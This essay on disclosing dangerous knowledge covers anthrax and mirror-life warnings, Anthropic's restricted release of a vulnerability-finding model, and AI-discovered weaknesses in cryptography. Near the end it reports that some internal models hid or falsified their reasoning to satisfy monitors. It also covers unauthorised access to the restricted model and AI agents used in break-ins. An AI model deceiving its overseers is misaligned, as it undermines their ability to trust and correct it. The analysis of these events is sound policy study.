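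Researchers rarely have a wrongdoer's own account of where he got an idea, written privately to a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there.

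The memo may not be literally accurate. Al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warnings may therefore have directed an existing interest toward germs, which is still what Bostrom's theory predicts.

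The programme failed. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, al-Zawahiri got rid of him in 2000, and the invasion forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. So the publicity led to an attempt but no known attack. The claim that had impressed al-Zawahiri, that such weapons were easy to make, proved badly wrong for al-Qaeda. Officials who warn the public about a weapon could at least avoid describing it as cheap and simple.

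This remains the strongest evidence for silence, because Cohen's audience could do little with what he told them. Viewers couldn't vaccinate themselves, and the hospitals and health officials who could prepare for an attack would have learned more from a private briefing.

### Warning about mirror life

In December 2024, the month of the DNA-screening preprint, 38 scientists took the opposite course by publicly describing the danger of mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the other forms throughout. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread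 around the world and kill people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one.

When 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, nobody could make one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still puts the possibility ten to 30 years away. The scientists knew that they were drawing attention to something dangerous. They went ahead largely because they expected the danger to come from well-meaning colleagues, who would keep working towards a mirror bacterium if nobody objected. Some of the 38 had themselves held that goal for years.

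The idea was also already public. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a 1992 letter to Science and a 2010 magazine article that both mentioned the danger. Neither stopped the work, so it seems that a published fact can go unnoticed for 32 years by the people who need it. The 2024 warning, which came with a technical report of about 300 pages, was much more effective. Two of its authors write in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as they know, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting in February 2025. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. However, only a few scientists had been pursuing the goal,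 and a secret laboratory would not have made its work public.

Some biologists think the alarm is premature. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others worry that a broad moratorium would block early research with medical uses. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules that aren't meant for building an organism, but frightened funders may overlook this.

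The two groups made opposite choices mainly because different people had to act. Horvitz could list the firms that needed to change their software. The mirror-life group needed to reach every biologist who might take up the project and everyone who might fund it, in any country, which no private briefing could have done. Horvitz's group could also wait for a patch. Adamala and colleagues thought that no countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread, so keeping quiet would only have let the work advance.

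Any attacker with the right skills could have exploited the gap in DNA screening that same week. Creating mirror life, by contrast, would cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion according to 80,000 Hours, which is at least 125,000 times what al-Qaeda set aside for its weapons in 1999. A funding agency that reads the warning can turn down a grant application the same day, but a terrorist can't use it for now. That advantage depends on the cost staying high, so a scientist who discovered a cheap way to make mirror bacteria would have good reason to tell very few people.

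## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Horvitz's group repaired DNA-screening software before telling the public why it needed repair. In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar problem with ordinary software, on a far larger scale, but told the public at the start. Its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws that programmers had missed for decades and write the code to exploit them. On 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use the model to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

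Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, and gave $4 million to groups that support *open-source* software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. This was a nearly pure example of an announced restricted release, although many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

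### What Anthropic told and what it withheld

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

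One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The search's thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos Preview also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a finished one by morning. Such a tool greatly widens what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", because its users need very little skill.

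Anthropic withheld the model, and it also withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because nobody had patched them yet. Its main examples were flaws that already had patches.

The announcement helped imitators less than OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 had, because the search procedure was useless without the model. But it revealed that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every rival was already pursuing. Knowing this probably didn't speed rivals up much, but it suggested that their models would gain the same ability.

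### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of America's largest banks to a short-notice meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. JPMorgan's chief executive couldn't, but his bank was the only one among Anthropic's named partners, so he probably needed the warning less than the others did.

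The officials at this meeting hadn't needed the news to learn about Mythos, because Anthropic had already discussed the model with the US government. Publicity better explains what happened next. On Friday 10 April, the Bank of Canada met the country's main banks to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting with banks and insurers. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had urged all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as hidden flaws came to light. The Bank of Canada might have heard about Mythos without the publicity, since central banks also talk to one another privately, but a water company or a small hospital probably would not have.

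Organisations without the model still benefited when others used it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital needs only to install the update. But Microsoft would not check the hospital's own booking system or notice a server it had left open to the internet. The named partners were also all American. On 2 June, eight weeks after the first group received access, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

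The bank meeting produced no public statement or written record. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objects to this in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. If hackers later break into one of the five banks, its shareholders may sue the directors for ignoring a warning, and neither side will have a record of the warning. Shah wants regulators to give everyone who attends such a meeting a confidential summary, which each company's board would have to consider. He would also invite large energy and healthcare organisations. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help the thousands of smaller banks that weren't invited, because he doesn't ask the regulators to publish anything.

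Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a broader complaint in a June letter to Bessent. She wrote that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to the model. The administration had by then cut almost a third of the staff at CISA, the federal agency that scans banks' systems for weaknesses and reports what it finds to them. Warren is a political opponent, and much of her letter is about bank regulation in general, but she has a point, because a warning does less good if the people who could help others act on it have lost their jobs.

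### The users Anthropic didn't choose

The unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview belonged to a private online forum, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune reports that they guessed the model's location with help from the contractor among them, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two weeks later they were still using the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

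Bloomberg learned of this apparently harmless group only because someone was willing to talk and to provide screenshots and a live demonstration. A criminal gang would have kept quiet, so the lack of other reports isn't very reassuring.

The timing is consistent with an attention hazard, since the group gained access on the first day it could have read about the model. But the announcement did not create the contractor's access or cause the information leak. If Anthropic had said nothing, an insider could still have found the model, and potential victims would have known less about what he had.

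### Why finding outran fixing

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the first version to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), so readers can compare it with later versions.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
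| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

(The first row isn't quite consistent, because the May figure covers Mythos Preview alone and the November figure covers all of Anthropic's models.)

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%. But the number waiting for a patch roughly tripled, because Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day and maintainers were patching about three.

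The first delay comes before maintainers are told about the flaws, while six outside security firms reproduce them, judge their severity and write the reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws, about a sixth of the total, and found 94% of them genuine. Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without this check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

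In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many of the maintainers who have to write the patches are volunteers who were already struggling with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic also said in May that most of its reports were still within the usual 90 days and that it expected many more patches soon. By November, those 90 days had passed. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. By comparison, makers fixed about 85% of the flaws reported by Project Zero within 90 days. But Project Zero sends far fewer reports, and many go to rich companies with paid staff. Some of the 967 must also be false alarms, harmless bugs or flaws that somebody fixed without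 telling Anthropic.

Companies did much better at fixing flaws in their own code, where they didn't have to persuade outsiders to do the work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model that was already on general sale.

The backlog is also a risk in itself, because Anthropic now holds descriptions of tens of thousands of possible flaws, most of them unreported. Anyone who stole them would have something like the stockpile the National Security Agency lost before WannaCry, though with far fewer finished exploits.

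### Proving a secret without telling it

Anthropic withheld the details, which made its claims hard to check, so it published a *hash* of each finding. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash, or to write another document with the same hash.

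Anthropic writes up a flaw, publishes a hash of the text and keeps the text secret. After the disclosure period, it publishes the text, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that Anthropic already had exactly that text when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal the documents behind their first hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

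By November the list of hashes had 7,349 entries. Withdrawn findings stay on the list and are marked, so Anthropic can't quietly drop its mistakes. But outsiders can't tell whether a hash represents a real finding or nonsense until Anthropic publishes the text. The dates on the list don't prove much either, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online.

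The hashes also warn nobody. Unlike Project Zero's notices, they don't name the product, and their only purpose is to keep Anthropic honest later.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck checked the detailed list in September and found only 202 patched flaws, while the dashboard gave a total of 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The list also had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people were finding some of the same flaws.

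Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that their own contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. VulnCheck sells competing vulnerability information, so it has an interest in finding fault, but maintainers know best how people use their software. The phrase "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" probably overstated the number by a factor of nearly two, though there would still be thousands.

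### Was it really a leap?

Schneier thought the announcement was very good publicity. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), he described its "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". He was blunter in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), where he complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically, that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. He also said it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models.

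Three days later, the research group Epoch AI published the best review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement.

Schneier has a good case on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview gave them five findings, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The model's main advantage may be fewer false alarms, which matters a good deal when human checking is the bottleneck.

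Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and put it roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute also found an improvement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks.

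Still, Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so some laboratory would probably have reached the same level by about November 2026 without Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it would offer only to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Five weeks later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits.

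Epoch AI disputes part of this, placing the ordinary GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead of the trend. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Either way, the lead was a matter of months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both models beat the AI Security Institute's forecast, which already had AI's hacking ability doubling every 4.7 months.

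Two laboratories can each restrict a model by choosing their customers, but anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. By late June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such models had made the debate over who should have Mythos irrelevant.

### Nine weeks, and what they were for

If a capability is going to spread anyway, the point of restricting it is to gain time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*, and proposes using it to prepare. She explains that the best model costs more to build each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government that tried to keep a given hacking ability from criminals forever would therefore have to monitor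 a growing number of people, with declining success.

A developer can lengthen the buffer in Toner's account by delaying the capability's spread, or somebody can forecast the capability earlier. This is the best argument for combining restriction with publicity, because the restriction slows attackers while the announcement lets defenders start work. A quiet release would give the same delay, but defenders outside the chosen group would not know to use it.

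On 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, it had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic had been developing safeguards since at least April, so it could change its mind without contradicting itself, but it did so quickly and on a question outsiders could hardly judge.

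If the safeguards worked, the buffer did not end in June. Security professionals still have to apply for versions with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has offered in three tiers since October. The buffer therefore lasted at least nine weeks, and its true length depends on how well the safeguards hold and how good the open models are.

The large technology companies used the time well. In the first month or so, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious, and one security company's next release had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic also says that the project prompted many organisations without access to check their code with models already on sale. If so, publicity had a benefit that a private briefing would not have had.

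Volunteer maintainers got much less out of the restricted release. They lacked people to check reports and write patches, and Anthropic donated only $4 million while offering $100 million of free use of a model that added to their work. The US government did not start anything like the training that Toner suggests for power companies, hospitals and other essential services. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Those rules would apply to future releases and would not patch existing software.

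Patching also creates risks, because attackers study patches. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into attacks before most people had installed the fix. A record number of patches therefore protects organisations that update quickly but leaves slower ones more exposed.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The feared wave of attacks did not come for some months. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation, although Linux developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

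Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true if AI was helping criminals break in through old weaknesses rather than new ones, or if victims took some weeks to report the attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used programs that let an AI model carry out a break-in step by step. Security testers had built such programs to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

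The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the programs could do only what a typical attacker could already do, but they were faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could run without rest. A password key that somebody had forgotten to delete might once have sat unnoticed for years, but an AI agent could find it in minutes. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

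The rise in these attacks does not prove that the restricted release of Mythos Preview failed. The NCSC attributed the attacks largely to free hacking programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have stopped most of them. Project Glasswing could not have stopped them either, because it looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, and these attackers got in through forgotten keys and unprotected connections.

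The lack of observed novel attacks doesn't show that the release worked, either. The partners may have fixed the flaws in time, or criminals may not have needed new flaws while the old ones were so easy to use. The zero-day attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study went unnoticed for a long time, so somebody could have begun using a flaw found by a Mythos-class model in June without our knowing about it yet.

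A lack of public knowledge about the capability also cannot explain much of the damage. By autumn, AI hacking had been in the news for months, and the intelligence agencies of five countries had issued a joint warning in June. The victims mostly needed to delete old keys, install updates and require a second proof of identity at login. They could have learned all of this before Mythos Preview existed, and many had presumably heard it but not acted on it.

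On 1 December the NCSC raised its warning again, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two newer models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

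## Cryptographic findings and unreleased models in 2026

The day after the NCSC raised its warning about AI hacking, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked for a change that will take years. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The NSA announced that the weaknesses existed but did not say where they were.

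### Why cryptography is slow to repair

When a customer opens her bank's website, her phone and the bank's computer agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening. This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to undo. A computer can multiply two long prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product if they are long enough. An older method, RSA, relies on this. Newer methods rely on a different problem involving elliptic curves, and one widely used curve is P-256. The same mathematics lets the bank add a digital signature, which the phone checks to make sure it isn't connected to an impostor.

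A weakness in such a method is a shortcut for undoing the calculation. Cryptographers may call a method "broken" once somebody finds a better shortcut than they thought possible, even if it is still too slow to use. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. A shortcut needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take the same computer 40,000 years, while one needing 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. Someone who hears only that a weakness exists can't tell whether an attack using it would take weeks or thousands of years.

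A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method, unlike an ordinary software flaw, affects every program that uses the method. The fix is usually to switch to another method, which both ends of a connection must support. If a bank switches right away, customers with old phones can't connect, so it will probably keep the old method running as well.

Digital signatures are harder to replace. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) explains that an attacker who can forge the old kind can fool any device that still accepts it, even if the device also accepts the replacement. Some equipment needs a new circuit board to change signature methods. Hurst, who has worked on such changes, recalls that American agencies had until December 2009 to adopt signatures for their internet addresses. Nearly 17 years later, official scans still find some agencies that haven't.

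Some of the damage can't be undone, because a spy agency can record a bank's encrypted messages today and read them once it has a working attack, even if the bank has changed its system by then.

NIST, the American standards institute, has already approved replacements, called *post-quantum* methods, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. The switch to them had begun before anybody announced the new weaknesses, but it was slow. In June, the White House told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Britain's timetable puts the most important work before January 2031.

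### What the companies told the government

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) announced the findings on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

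VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had made similar disclosures "to a lesser extent", and that the private conversations with the government had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with there being no immediate threat, since an attack may be possible for a rich laboratory but out of reach for everyone else.

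For several months, the weaknesses were known to a few companies and officials and hidden from nearly everyone who relied on the affected methods. The secrecy ended on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies supported the NSA that night. They included Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed.

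The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to go beyond secrecy and pause their cryptography research. The agency also asked them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

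By the time of their statement on 5 December, the companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they announced no pause, and they defended testing models for this ability before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

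That doesn't prove that all the research continued. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a 30 November report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI may therefore have limited some of its own work, whether or not the NSA was the reason. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company had paused. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was still considering limits.

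Anthropic had been much more open about weaknesses that threatened nobody. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods. On 30 November Anthropic published a third result, a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. It would require a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

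### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants laboratories to be careful about disclosure without slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that defenders may need time to assess a discovery and prepare a remedy before the details are published. But she argues that people can trust a cryptographic method only because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If the best new tools are no longer used to look for weaknesses, the methods are no safer and their users know less about them. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

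Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field's health. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest but mainly on whether others would soon find the same shortcut anyway. If a foreign laboratory is likely to find it within a year, an American pause would give up most of the warning and prevent little. If only two or three laboratories could find it in the next five years, a pause could cover most of the time needed to replace the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the first situation is more likely, although they have similar models and staff.

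The best argument for a pause is that research creates something to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the laboratories' work and use it to make its own progress. Thieves had already taken EternalBlue from the NSA, but Microsoft could patch the flaw it exploited. A stolen attack on P-256 would stay useful for years and would also open messages recorded earlier. An idea is also easier to steal than a model, because the thief may need only a few pages of mathematics or a conversation with someone who has read them.

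There is also a good case for not disclosing that the weaknesses exist. The announcement was supposed to withhold their location, but outsiders began working it out the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency had told operators to look for curves like P-256 but had not listed RSA. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. By 5 December, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was considering how strong such curves would be if the rumours were true.

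Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that such news mainly helps very capable people. In cryptography, these include foreign intelligence services, which employ excellent mathematicians and may already have stored the messages they want to read. Knowing roughly where to look could save them a lot of time.

The government could perhaps have avoided helping attackers by demanding faster upgrades and citing only the already well-known danger from quantum computers. It already had an executive order and a deadline to tighten. This seems to be the strongest alternative to the announcement, because it would protect defenders without showing attackers where to look. But in 2023 the NSA and its partners were already publicly advising organisations to list the cryptography they used, talk to suppliers and plan the change. A tighter deadline justified by the same danger might have produced the same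 slow progress, and eight competing companies would have had trouble explaining why they suddenly endorsed it late at night.

It is too early to say whether the real reason worked better. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the completion of their own upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, but they knew what the weaknesses were. We can't infer from this how fast a company will move when it knows only that weaknesses exist.

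### What a bank can do with the warning

A bank can do quite a lot without knowing the details, because the remedy doesn't depend on them. It can find out which methods its systems use and which messages must stay secret for many years, then protect those messages with *hybrid* encryption, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to defeat both. Valsorda recommends this as the first step, and much current software supports it. A maintainer can add the new methods to a program and make it easier to change methods again. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), this ability to change is now a better measure of readiness than faith in any one method.

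The warning also helps inside an organisation. Hurst imagines a buyer who wants equipment that can change its cryptography. If the purchasing department asks why the contract should require this, the buyer can now cite the NSA.

Missing details matter most when the full remedy isn't ready. Suppose a bank has 20,000 card terminals that can't use post-quantum signatures until 2029. It could leave them on P-256, or spend several million pounds moving them to RSA or a larger curve. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. Prince told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), he later retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Hurst thought the public wording couldn't settle the matter, since the NSA had recommended the larger curve and RSA long before. If Prince's first advice was right,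 the bank could spend the money and still be exposed.

The bank also can't judge how urgent this is compared with its other problems. The same engineers have to install the many ordinary patches, and a flaw that lets criminals take over a server this week may well matter more. Garrett (2026) observed in *What do we do with keys?* that people had read the NSA's advice to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that by Saturday a US official was assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

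Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause failures of their own. He reports that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and that NIST named no methods in its only statement. That left companies relying on social media and guesswork. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them. He has no evidence that it did, but notes that the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

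The agencies could have followed Project Zero's example by naming the affected family of methods and withholding the attack. On 2 December, a reasonable argument against this was that it would have helped attackers narrow their search. That argument was much weaker after three days of increasingly specific rumours. A foreign service would still have learned from official confirmation that it wasn't wasting its effort, but every bank would also have learned which equipment to replace first.

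### Models kept inside the laboratory

The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, and some people in the laboratories think similar models should stay unreleased. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described models far more powerful than any on sale and said many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so we can't tell what share of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them.

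One proposal is for the companies to keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders only products for specific purposes, such as science or business. Customers then couldn't misuse the full model, and contractors like the one who helped a private forum reach Mythos Preview would have fewer ways to get access. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

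Anthropic is right about this, though it also has commercial reasons for wanting to sell models. Staff still use an internal model for research and to build its successors. An employee can misuse it, a thief can copy it, and it can act against its instructions. According to Mills, unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents.

Keeping a model internal also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what it can do. The organisations that had access to Mythos Preview could at least test Anthropic's claims about it.

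The government apparently knows more about unreleased models than the public does. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines them more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how it handled the cryptography. Secret reviews may well stop a dangerous release. But if officials reject a model because of a new ability, rival models will probably acquire the same ability, and the people it could be used against will have had no warning.

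### What published proofs reveal

Mathematical proofs give outsiders an unusual way to judge what these hidden models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model produced proofs for hundreds of other problems. A company can exaggerate a test score, but anyone with enough training can check a proof, and a computer can check one written in a suitable language. A correct proof therefore shows the minimum the model could do with whatever help it had.

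It doesn't show how much help that was, what it cost or how often the model failed. OpenAI's October papers are unusually informative about failures. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had attempted about 4,000. By those figures, the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems it tried, all of which had resisted human experts. Without the number of attempts, readers couldn't have known whether the model nearly always succeeded or had tried many more problems than it solved.

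Companies also choose which results to publish. Public-key cryptography rests on problems in number theory and related fields, so a model that is very good at such mathematics might threaten it. The NSA and its partners made this connection on 2 December. An attentive cryptographer could have made it in October from the published proofs, and would have had good reason to hurry. But she couldn't have known that the companies had already found weaknesses in methods she was using, because they held those results back.

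A proof also doesn't reveal much about how a model behaves. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them, and a model that does this could still produce a flawless proof.

### Who has to be told

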